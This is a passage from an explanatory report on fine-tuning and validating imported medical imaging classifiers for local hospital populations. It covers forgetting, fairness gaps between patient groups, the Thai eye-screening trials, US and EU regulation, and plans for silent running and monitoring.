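In that simulation, a study of 500 people included about 50 with depression. The Beijing test had 125 scans from Alzheimer's patients, so if imaging scores behave similarly, its reported sensitivity of 95.2% was perhaps a percentage point or two too high. Tests on 10 or 20 patients would overstate sensitivity by much more. The remedy is to choose the threshold within the training data, as *Small-Data Deep Learning* did with an inner split, and apply it unchanged to the test patients.

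### A plan for 200 scans

Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled scans, each from a different patient, and 60 show the disease. (If some patients had repeat scans, it should count patients rather than scans.) It wants to know whether to fine-tune an imported classifier. The table compares four ways to use the scans. The intervals assume that the classifier detects about nine in ten patients with the disease and has an AUC of 0.85.

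| Use of the 200 scans | Positive scans for adaptation | Positive scans for testing | 95% interval for sensitivity | Margin on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the classifier unchanged | 0 | 60 | 80% to 95% | ±0.06 |
| Adapt on 100, test on 100 | 30 | 30 | 74% to 97% | ±0.08 |
| Adapt on 160, test on 40 | 48 | 12 | 65% to 99% | ±0.13 |
| Nested cross-validation in five parts | 48 in each round | 60 in total | about 80% to 95% | about ±0.06 |

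The hospital should start by running the classifier unchanged on all 200 patients, at its developers' threshold. A collapse like the one on the Chinese tumour slides would be easy to detect, because an AUC of 0.65 would have a confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.73. A drop in AUC of 0.05, typical of outside tests, would be hard to distinguish from no drop. If the 200 are representative of the clinic's patients, the hospital can also check the average prediction by comparing observed with expected cases. For a well-calibrated classifier, the ratio of observed to expected cases would usually fall between 0.81 and 1.24.

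Next, the hospital should use nested cross-validation to compare the unchanged classifier with three alternatives on the same test patients: the classifier with a local threshold, a fine-tuned version, and a network trained from scratch. Each round leaves 160 patients for adaptation, 48 of them with the disease. If the developer held out a fifth of the 160 for validation, a threshold for 90% sensitivity would depend on one or two of about ten positive scans. Cross-validating within the 160 is better because the developer can then set the threshold from the scores of all 48 patients with the disease. The developer should then repeat the whole procedure with perhaps ten different random divisions. The intervals in the last row are slightly too narrow because the five models share most of their training patients.

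Even with 60 local patients who have the disease, the hospital could miss a useful improvement. Suppose the classifier catches 48 of them unchanged and 54 after fine-tuning, a rise from 80% to 90%. If the fine-tuned version caught nine patients the original missed and missed three the original caught, only those twelve help show which version is better. A fair coin tossed twelve times splits 9 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 15% of the time, so the ten-point gain could well be luck. If fine-tuning had gained six patients and lost none, the same rise would be much harder to attribute to chance, because six tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time.

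With 200 scans, the hospital can find out whether the imported classifier fails badly, whether its predictions are roughly right on average, and whether fine-tuning makes a large difference. It cannot check calibration across the whole range of scores, for which the usual minimum is 200 patients with the disease, or choose between two training methods whose AUCs differ by 0.02. Cross-validation also does not test the final model, and if the developer trains that model on all 200 patients, it can only be tested on new ones. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 138 new patients with the disease, or roughly 460 scans if the same proportion of patients have the disease.

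## Whether adaptation helps every patient or moves the errors

Suppose that 1,000 Alzheimer's patients at a city hospital include 800 Koreans and 200 white people. A network trained elsewhere detects the disease in 76% of the Korean patients and 88% of the white patients, 784 people in all. After fine-tuning on local cases, most of them Korean, it detects 85% and 78%, or 836 people. Overall sensitivity rises by about five points, but the network misses 20 more white patients.

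In this example, fine-tuning made the network worse on patients like those in its source cohort, which is called forgetting. An average can also hide uneven gains within the new cohort, where performance improves for patients of one age, sex or ethnicity but not for others. An adapted network may also outperform the original but still do worse than one trained from scratch on the same local cases, which is called negative transfer.

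### Negative transfer

Two surveys, *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) and *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), measure negative transfer in the same way:

gap = error of the adapted network − error of a network trained from scratch,

with both errors measured on target patients. If the gap is above zero, the source model did harm. The second survey gives a mechanism. When the source data differ too much from the target data, the starting weights respond to unsuitable features, and fine-tuning does not fully undo this. The network may then overfit more than one that started from random weights.

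The gap also depends on the number of local cases, because a network trained from scratch on many cases is harder to outperform. That is probably why fine-tuning did not help Wee and colleagues recognise MCI in ADNI's first wave.

Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, report a possible case of fine-tuning doing worse than training from scratch when there are very few images. They fine-tuned RETFound, the retinal foundation model, to detect diabetic eye damage in Brazilian patients, and also trained the same architecture from scratch. With about 850 training images, fine-tuning reached an AUC of 0.917 and training from scratch reached 0.653. With about 85 images, fine-tuning reached 0.536 and training from scratch 0.567. But these last two scores are close to guessing, and the test set held only about 425 images,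 so each AUC is uncertain by about 0.05. The safer reading is that 85 images were too few for either method.

A hospital can't easily predict which source model will cause negative transfer, so it has to try the candidates. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) cites evidence that a small, closely related source dataset often transfers better than a large, less related one, but notes that there is no reliable way to identify the better source in advance.

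### How a network forgets

Fine-tuning minimises error only on local cases, so it doesn't account for how each step affects accuracy on source patients. A weight that helped the network recognise disease in the source cohort will change whenever a different value fits the local scans slightly better. *What is Wrong with Continual Learning in Medical Image Segmentation?* (2020) describes how networks trained on one dataset after another adapt too strongly to the latest one.

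Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020), in *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, trained a network on ChestX-ray14, an American collection with labels for 14 findings, then fine-tuned it on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. The network's average AUC on ChestX-ray14 fell from 0.811 to 0.771. The loss was largest for some findings that the Boston labels leave out. The fine-tuned network detected hernias with an AUC of 0.613, whereas a network trained on both collections together reached 0.918.

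Developers limit forgetting by freezing weights, which is the simplest method, by penalising changes to them, or by keeping some source cases in the training data. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) describes a network that classified kidney CT scans with 99% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned all its weights on a new kind of scan, its accuracy on kidneys fell to 27%. When they froze the network and trained small added modules instead, kidney accuracy didn't change, but accuracy on the new scans was about four points lower than with full fine-tuning. A new kind of scan is a much bigger change than a new population, so forgetting between populations should usually be milder. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a network that outlines structures in gynaecological scans. When only the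 layers near the middle were changed, the network kept its old abilities but learned little. Changing more layers helped it learn more but sharply increased forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation lets every weight move but charges for the movement. The developer minimises

L(θ) = L_local(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,source)²,

where L_local is the error on local cases, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,source is its value in the source model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the source model's predictions are to that weight, so the penalty mostly protects the weights that matter for source patients. Someone has to calculate F from the source scans, so the source institution would need to release it along with the weights.

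The results are sensitive to the choice of λ. In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) took a network trained to grade breast density on mammograms from 33 institutions and adapted it to a single Boston hospital. They scored it by kappa, which measures agreement with the reference grades beyond chance (1 is perfect). With a very strong penalty, kappa stayed at 0.67 on the source data but reached only 0.23 at the new hospital. The best compromise gave 0.66 on the source data and 0.62 at the new hospital, while training on both datasets together gave 0.67 on each. They also found that part of the forgetting came from the running averages that many networks use to rescale each layer's output. Keeping the source averages during fine-tuning reduced the forgetting.

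Another penalty, Learning Without Forgetting, acts on the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before fine-tuning, the developer runs the source model on the local scans and records its scores. Fine-tuning then penalizes the network for departing from either the local diagnoses or the recorded scores. This method needs neither F nor the source scans. Lenga and colleagues applied it only to the seven findings without Boston labels and compared it with the alternatives.

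| Method | What it needs besides the source weights | AUC on source collection | AUC on Boston collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | F for every weight | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Learning Without Forgetting | Nothing | 0.811 | 0.824 |
| Replay of 20% of source scans | Those scans | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| Training on all scans together | All source scans | 0.819 | 0.826 |

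Learning Without Forgetting kept the source AUC at its original level with almost no loss in Boston. The unchanged network's average AUC in Boston was 0.783, but only over the seven findings that both collections label. Plain fine-tuning reached about 0.84 on those seven, so adaptation helped more than a comparison of the averages suggests.

The last two rows of the table are forms of replay, which mixes source cases into the local training data. *Stable-Drift* (Theofilou, Thota and colleagues, 2025) tested replay on chest CT scans from two hospitals, one where about 60% of patients had COVID-19 and one where about 10% did. Plain fine-tuning raised a network's accuracy at the second hospital from 88.2% to 95.3% but cut it at the first from 94.2% to 51.8%. Replaying a random 10% or so of the first hospital's image slices gave 90.7% at the second hospital and 92.2% at the first. Choosing the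 slices whose features had changed most in a trial run of fine-tuning gave 93.8% at the second and 92.5% at the first.

These accuracies can mislead, because 395 of the second hospital's 448 test patients were uninfected. A network that classified every patient as uninfected would have scored 88.2%, exactly what the unchanged network scored. A new threshold might also have recovered some of the accuracy lost at the first hospital, because the old one may not have suited its mostly infected patients. AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, would have settled this, but Theofilou and colleagues don't report them. Fine-tuning lowered the per-patient accuracy of a second network, a ResNet-50, from 93.2% to 71.6% at the first hospital and from 88.7% to 69.9% at the second.

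### When forgetting matters

A hospital in Seoul that fine-tunes its own copy of a network and uses it only on Korean patients loses little if the copy no longer works in Boston. Hospitals in Boston can keep using the original weights.

Forgetting matters when one set of weights must serve both populations, as in a hospital in a mixed city or a company that sells one classifier in several countries. Gupta, Singh and colleagues point out that it is also a problem for regulators, because a model that a developer fine-tunes after approval may no longer meet the required standard on its original test set.

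The hernia result suggests that forgetting can also harm a hospital that serves a single population. If its 200 labelled scans include no cases of a rare finding, fine-tuning may make the network worse at detecting it, and a test set drawn from the same scans will not show the loss.

A company serving several countries could freeze one large network and train a small module for each country. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. After the Stanford module was added, the AUC on Boston X-rays fell only from 0.752 to 0.740. The Boston module itself had not changed, so the fall probably came from X-rays that the system sent to the wrong module. When the system was not told where an X-ray came from, it identified the origin correctly 75% of the time overall and 65% when both collections counted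 equally, compared with 50% by chance. A hospital that knows which module is its own can skip this step. A hospital with an ethnically mixed population would need to choose a module for each patient, which raises the question of whether to use separate models for ethnic groups.

Little of this evidence comes from clinics that updated a model repeatedly. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* finds no evidence yet that favors any one method of continual adaptation for clinical use.

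### Whether a fair model stays fair elsewhere

A hospital that imports a classifier trained to make similar errors in different groups needs to know whether it will still do so on local patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four labels (no finding, fluid around the lung, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and race with sex), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. One method was ordinary training. Most of the others try to even out results across groups, for example by giving small groups more weight or removing group information from the features. They then tested the networks on X-rays from Stanford, Alicante, Hanoi and two collections from Bethesda.

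The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of sick people whom the network classifies as healthy. Under ordinary training, the gap between the oldest and youngest adults in Boston reached 30 percentage points. The corrective methods closed a 20-point age gap for enlarged heart there while keeping a similar AUC.

The overall AUC in Boston predicted the AUC elsewhere well, but the fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict the gap elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, the researchers checked whether the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. In five combinations, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. For lung fluid and age, it was very strong, at 0.98.

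In a transfer in the opposite direction, a network trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate, only 0.1 percentage points higher for women. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues tested networks without adapting them to the new hospitals. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the results on race come from two American hospitals and cannot show what would happen in Asia or Africa. Still, the fairness gaps changed even between those two hospitals, which is good reason not to rely on a developer's fairness report.

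Closing a gap in error rates between groups can make other measures worse. For the "no finding" label, the networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) also warns that forcing error rates to be equal often lowers overall performance, in which case the gap can shrink because results for the better-served group get worse.

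### Gaps that open during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on few cases could widen the gaps in performance between patient groups, because a small sample may include hardly anyone from the smaller groups. Queiroz and colleagues tested for this in their Brazilian patients by reducing the training set in steps and measuring the difference in AUC between the best and worst of four age groups, and between men and women.

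| Training images (approximate) | AUC after fine-tuning | Gap between age groups | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0.917 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| 640 | 0.865 | 0.164 | 0.006 |
| 425 | 0.813 | 0.139 | 0.002 |
| 210 | 0.689 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| 85 | 0.536 | 0.088 | 0.024 |

The performance gap between age groups roughly tripled as the training set shrank from 850 images to 210. It narrowed at 85 images, but only because the network performed close to chance for everyone. The gap between the sexes stayed small throughout.

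Chance probably explains part of the age result. People aged 51 to 75 supplied 57% of the images, so the other three groups shared fewer than 200 test images. The AUC of a small group varies a lot by chance, so the gap between the highest and lowest of the four AUCs will be large even if the network is equally accurate at all ages. This effect is weaker in the comparison between men and women, since both groups were large. The data can't be used to compare ethnic groups, because the dataset records only nationality and every patient was Brazilian.

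In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) studied photographs of 420 eyes from 210 people. Glaucoma affected 87 of the eyes, and the healthy people were younger than the patients. Removing the parts of RETFound's features that track age and sex lowered its AUC for glaucoma by 0.057. The network could have been treating older eyes as diseased, or ageing and glaucoma could change the eye in similar ways. To find out which, Sharma paired each glaucoma eye with a healthy eye from a person within two years of the same age, which gave 79 pairs. Among these pairs, the removal did not lower the AUC, so the network had been using age as a shortcut, which the original AUC had not revealed.

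Fine-tuning RETFound on this dataset left the AUC unchanged but nearly doubled how closely the glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes. Healthy older people would therefore be more likely to get false alarms. The same could happen with any small sample whose healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, such as the Singapore cohort that Wee and colleagues used.

Better average performance does not reliably narrow the gaps between patient groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, froze a foundation model and trained three kinds of classifier on top of it with MIMIC-CXR. The most complex one, which combined features from four depths of the network, had the highest AUC for all eight labels (for pneumonia, 0.855 against 0.791 for the simplest). But it narrowed the differences between racial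 groups for some labels and widened them for others, compared with the simplest classifier.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues also found that features from the early layers, which carried the least information about race, produced the largest gaps. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite, that networks with less information about a group in their features tended to be fairer, both in Boston and elsewhere. The results may conflict because Gupta, Stanley and colleagues compared AUCs, while Yang and colleagues compared errors at a fixed threshold. A network that scores every Black patient too low by the same amount keeps its AUC within that group but misses more Black patients at a shared threshold.

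*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared groups across 133 imaging models, each using one threshold for all patients, and traced the differences to that shared threshold. If this is correct, a hospital could close many of the gaps without retraining by setting a threshold for each group, although it would then have to assign every patient to a group.

Methods designed to reduce gaps between patient groups have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues measured smaller gaps after training on source and local data together. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that balancing the fine-tuning data for chest X-ray models by type of image raised accuracy within those subgroups by about 0.03, and that balancing it by demographic group mattered less. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025), ordinary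 low-rank fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy gap between ethnic groups (3.95 points before, 3.80 after). One method that explicitly penalised the gap widened it to 6.04 points, and another cut it to 1.17. All the fine-tuned models were only about 53% accurate, so these gaps may be mostly noise.

### Separate models for ethnic groups

Some researchers would go further and build a separate model for each ethnic group. Where the relation between image and disease differs between groups, a single model trained mostly on white patients will mostly fit theirs, because they contribute most of the training error. A model tuned for Black patients can fit the relation that holds among them, and its developers have to collect those patients' scans and report how well it works on them.

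Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Search for Ethnic Minorities' Medical Segmentation Training Set*, selected training images for a network that outlines the optic disc and the cup inside it in photographs of the retina. The proportions of these two structures help doctors assess glaucoma, but the network doesn't diagnose disease. The dataset had 10,000 people, of whom 7,608 were white, 1,473 Black and 919 Asian. The researchers sorted the 8,000 training images into 100 clusters of similar images, measured how closely each cluster resembled the images of Black patients, and drew more training images from the closest clusters. Because they selected by appearance, the chosen set could include patients of any race.

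They fine-tuned one network on the selected images and another on the same number chosen at random. The table gives the overlap between the network's outlines and the experts', where 100 is a perfect match.

| Training images | Random selection | Selected to resemble Black patients' images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 500 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.4 | 74.8 |

Selecting the training images improved scores by about two points at each training set size. Going from 500 images to 1,000 improved them by eight or nine, so the obvious comparison is a network trained on all 8,000 images, which the researchers don't report. They also seem to have guided the selection with the Black patients' test images, though without the experts' outlines, which may have inflated the result. They give no scores for white or Asian patients, so we can't tell whether the gain came with worse results for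 those groups.

Some evidence supports the objection that separate models do worse because they have less data to learn from. In *Learning Unbiased Image Segmentation* (2023), a study of outlining structures on knee X-rays, separate models for white and Black patients had overlap scores of 0.797 and 0.801, while one model trained on a racially balanced set scored 0.836 and 0.832. Results for the two groups were nearly equal either way, but both did better with the shared model. In age-group experiments by Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, however, training on one group sometimes beat training on a mixture.

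Developers can train one model on everyone's cases and give the group's own cases more weight. Training a separate model for the group amounts to giving its cases all the weight, and under the theory of Ben-David and colleagues that is best only when those cases are numerous. With a few hundred, the jointly trained model should usually do better.

A hospital with separate models for white, Black and Asian patients would have no obvious choice for patients listed as "Other", who make up 20% of the Boston patients and 28% of the Stanford patients in the collections that Yang and colleagues used. It would have the same problem with a patient who has one Korean and one white parent. Where clerks guess a patient's race from a surname, a wrong guess would also put the patient through the wrong model.

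Building a separate model for each race also treats race as the cause of the difference. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that the link can vary between places and over time. A model built for Black patients in Boston might therefore learn the effects of poverty or late diagnosis there and apply them to a wealthy Black patient in Lagos. Doctors would also keep receiving different scores for similar scans after the conditions that produced the difference had changed. Yang and colleagues leave it to those who deploy the model to decide whether race should be used as a proxy for such causes.

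Hospitals can often adapt a classifier without using race. A model fine-tuned on every patient at a Seoul hospital fits that hospital's scanners, its referral habits and its patients' anatomy, and nobody has to classify patients by race to use it. In a mixed city, a model could adjust for measured differences between patients, such as head size or age. The hospital would still need to record ethnicity to test whether the model misses more disease in one group.

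## What must be shown before an adapted model is used on patients

Suppose a memory clinic has fine-tuned an imported Alzheimer's classifier and measured an AUC of 0.93 on local scans held out of training. The result shows that the classifier ranks those people well. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier will rank next month's patients as well, and no evidence that using it will improve their care.

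### What an AUC on past scans leaves out

Developers often test on people who clearly have the disease and people who clearly don't. Lu, Chen and colleagues, for example, left people with MCI or memory complaints out of the AUC they reported for Beijing, though memory clinics see many such people. Suppose a classifier marks 90 of 100 Alzheimer's patients and 10 of 100 healthy volunteers as positive, so its specificity is 90%. If the test also includes 200 clinic patients whose memory trouble has another cause, and the classifier marks 80 of them as positive, its specificity falls to 70%. Only half of its positive results are then correct, compared with 90% in the original test.

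Archived scans also tend to be cleaner than those from routine clinical work, because failed scans usually never reach the dataset. The archive comes from the machines the hospital had at the time, and a later upgrade can undo a local calibration, as it did in the British breast-screening programme.

The AUC does not measure how doctors respond to a classifier's scores. Doctors may ignore a correct warning because they distrust the classifier, or overlook a tumour it did not flag because they trust it too much. Even a correct warning helps only if the patient can get treatment. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use the classifier with similar patients whose doctors don't.

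### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand's screening programme for diabetic eye damage offers one of the best comparisons between a test on past images and a trial in clinics. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the country has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of them practise in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work.

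The same paper tested a Google classifier, developed mainly on photographs from American and Indian clinics, on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. The classifier detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but its specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%). All the photographs were clear enough to grade.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then tested the classifier at nine primary care sites. Staff photographed each patient's eyes, and the classifier immediately recommended for or against referral. Retina specialists read every image as a safeguard, and other specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. Among 7,651 patients, the classifier had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8%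 and 95.5% for the safeguard specialists. The classifier therefore worked well in a new population without retraining, but the two Thai studies defined disease differently, so their sensitivities are not directly comparable.

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, reports that the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images in the clinics for poor quality, and that poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted workflows also affected screening. Patients with ungradable photographs needed a referral, just like patients with disease, and the study referred 31.5% of its patients in all. The earlier test could not have predicted this many referrals because it had excluded ungradable photographs. A hospital that responded to the same problem by fine-tuning would have wasted its labelled cases, since a darker room might have helped more.

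The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the classifier saved anyone's sight. *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* came a little closer to measuring benefit, though it also had no comparison group. At four Thai centres, a model predicted which patients with mild or no disease would get worse, and staff scheduled those patients first for their next screening. The researchers measured how many of the patients who got worse were in the first half of the queue.

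How accurate a classifier must be depends on what happens to the people it flags. When researchers tested EyeArt, an American classifier, on about 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres, it wrongly flagged 46% of those who needed no referral (a specificity of 54%). That is acceptable in Britain, where a human grader checks the flagged photographs and the classifier could still halve the graders' workload. In rural Thailand, the same error rate would send 460 of every 1,000 such people on a long journey to a specialist.

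### One large test or a test at every site

Some researchers want developers to prove that a model works on outside patients before anyone relies on it. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) stress external validation and robustness tests because machine learning results often fail to reproduce in other healthcare settings. The review *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* adds that the outside data must differ in scanners, protocols, patients or health systems. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* recommends that independent investigators do the testing. A hospital that tests a model it adapted has an interest in the result and may make the same mistake in both steps.

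Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a model's passing a test on one or a few datasets is weak evidence that it will work at another hospital. Developers often choose those datasets because they are available, and the test cannot show how a hospital's staff will act on the scores. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before use and repeat the test regularly. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also doubt any single test in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

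Youssef and colleagues' strongest example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They would wonder how it could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and care are so different. The example applies less to imaging, because the appearance of tumours varies much less between those cities than hospital discharge practices do. But scanners and diagnostic standards still differ, so a local test remains worthwhile.

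A large external validation costs a small hospital nothing if the manufacturer pays, whereas a precise local estimate of sensitivity requires about 138 patients with the disease. One hundred hospitals would need 13,800 such patients between them, and each hospital would need new patients for each round of testing. A hospital that sees 60 such patients a year would take more than two years to complete one round, so its yearly test could detect only a large failure.

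The manufacturer's external validation tested the original weights, so once a hospital fine-tunes the model, that evidence shows that the starting point was good but not that the new model is. Hospitals also can't easily pool their local results if each has its own version of the model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests a sensible compromise, matching the testing to the intended use. A model for one institution needs tests on that institution's later patients, then a trial in which it influences no decisions, and in some cases a study of its effect on care. Testing at other institutions becomes important when they will use it too. On that principle, a hospital adapting a purchased classifier should ask the manufacturer for external results on the original and produce its own local results on the adapted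 version.

### What regulators allow after approval

A hospital in Seoul or Lagos answers to its own country's regulator, but American and European rules govern many of the products it might buy. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. New weights usually could have that effect, and so could a new default threshold.

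A 2022 law lets manufacturers seek advance permission for changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA explained what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A significant change outside the plan probably requires one.

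The 2024 text allows changes at a single clinical site, which it calls local adaptations, as long as the plan explains which local conditions justify them. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain the last layer on at least 200 scans from a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, test the result on 300 others, and keep the original weights if sensitivity falls below 85%. The plan must set the pass mark before retraining. It can also cover retraining on more data from a subpopulation if the device's original authorisation included those patients.

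The FDA says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This recommendation fits local adaptation badly, because the patients who matter for a model adapted to one hospital are that hospital's own. The manufacturer would have to justify testing on them, which the word "generally" allows.

The EU's AI Act, listed as in force on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, has a rule that applies to population shift. The Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for most diagnostic software. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. A company selling a classifier trained on ADNI to hospitals in Greece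 would need to consider whether its data suit Greek patients and clinics. The rule sets no minimum number of local patients.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Devices already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which could discourage a company from retraining an older classifier for a new population. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

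The rules may change again before they apply. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit some duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise device law and the Act's list of product laws, which could mean that the data rule no longer applies directly to medical devices. The 2026 regulation made that kind of change for machinery but not for medical devices.

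### Who is responsible when a hospital retrains a product

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Retraining the weights would often qualify. The original manufacturer must then give the hospital the information and technical access it needs, and the 2026 regulation added fines for failing to do so.

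Article 25 will also apply to medical devices from August 2028. Until then, under EU device law, anyone who alters a device in a way that could affect its compliance similarly takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Device law also lets hospitals make devices for their own use under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A hospital might be able to rely on this exemption if the available classifiers perform poorly on its patients.

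In the United States, a manufacturer's change control plan does not cover a hospital that retrains the product on its own. FDA regulations treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance as a remanufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a hospital that alters software only for its own patients. The table summarises the likely position, but a hospital should take legal advice before relying on it.

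| Change | United States | European Union, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital chooses a threshold that the manufacturer's instructions allow | Manufacturer stays responsible for the device | Manufacturer stays responsible for the device |
| Manufacturer retrains the model within a plan that regulators have assessed | Manufacturer, with no new submission | Manufacturer, with no new assessment |
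| Manufacturer retrains the model outside any such plan | Manufacturer, probably with a new submission | Manufacturer, probably with a new assessment |
| Hospital retrains the model by itself | Probably the hospital | The hospital, if the change is substantial |

A small hospital therefore has good reason to ask the manufacturer to retrain the model, or to change only the threshold if the model still generally gives higher scores to patients with the disease than to those without it.

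### The order of checks

The hospital should first run the classifier silently, with its weights fixed, on every eligible scan while doctors work as usual without seeing the scores. It should include every patient, not only those with a clear diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's mammography classifier this way in London. During the silent run, the hospital can also measure how many scans the software rejects and how long results take to arrive.

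Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent period. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the hospital then needs a second silent period to test the new version. A clinic that scans 40 people a month, 12 of them with the disease, would take nearly a year to find the 138 patients with the disease needed for a single precise test. Most small clinics will have to accept a less precise test.

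The next step is to set the local threshold on patients from the early months, then test it unchanged on later patients. This is closer to real use than a random split because the test includes any changes at the hospital in between.

The hospital should then break down the results by age, sex, ethnicity and scanner. These checks are imprecise. If 28 of the 138 patients belong to an ethnic minority and the classifier catches 25 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 73% to 96%, so the hospital could detect a large drop there but not a moderate one. The 2026 regulation allows European hospitals to use ethnicity records for these checks when checking for bias is strictly necessary and can't be done with other data, including anonymised data. Hospitals can't share the records with other parties under this rule, so the hospital would have to run the check itself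 instead of sending the records to the manufacturer.

As soon as doctors start using the scores, the hospital can monitor figures such as the share of scans the software rejects and the share it marks positive. These figures vary a lot when there are few scans. If the clinic with 40 scans a month normally gets positive results on 34% of them, chance alone would produce monthly figures between about 19% and 49%. Over three months the range narrows to between about 25% and 43%, so a quarterly check is more informative, but the clinic should still look into a sudden jump.

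Monitoring accuracy takes longer because it depends on diagnoses, and the classifier's scores may influence those diagnoses. If a doctor sees a low score and concludes that a sick patient is healthy, the hospital may never record the missed case. The hospital can reduce this problem by having a specialist diagnose a sample of patients, including some with low scores, without seeing the classifier's output.

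The hospital should write its rule for withdrawing the classifier before it starts using it, because staff who have come to depend on a classifier will find reasons to keep it. It could, for example, divide consecutive patients with confirmed disease into separate batches of 20 and suspend the classifier if it misses at least five in any batch. If the classifier's true sensitivity is still 90%, about 4% of batches will trigger the rule. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, about 76% will. Raising the limit to six misses would cut false alarms to about 1% of batches, but only about 58% of batches would then reveal the fall to 70%.

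The clinic with 12 such patients a month would complete about seven batches a year, so under the five-miss rule it would have roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one needless suspension each year. A suspension should therefore lead to a review, in which the hospital looks for a cause such as a new scanner and returns the classifier to silent running until it has tested a fix. The hospital should also suspend the classifier whenever it replaces or upgrades a scanner. Doctors have to read the scans unaided during a suspension, so the hospital needs to keep enough trained readers to do this.
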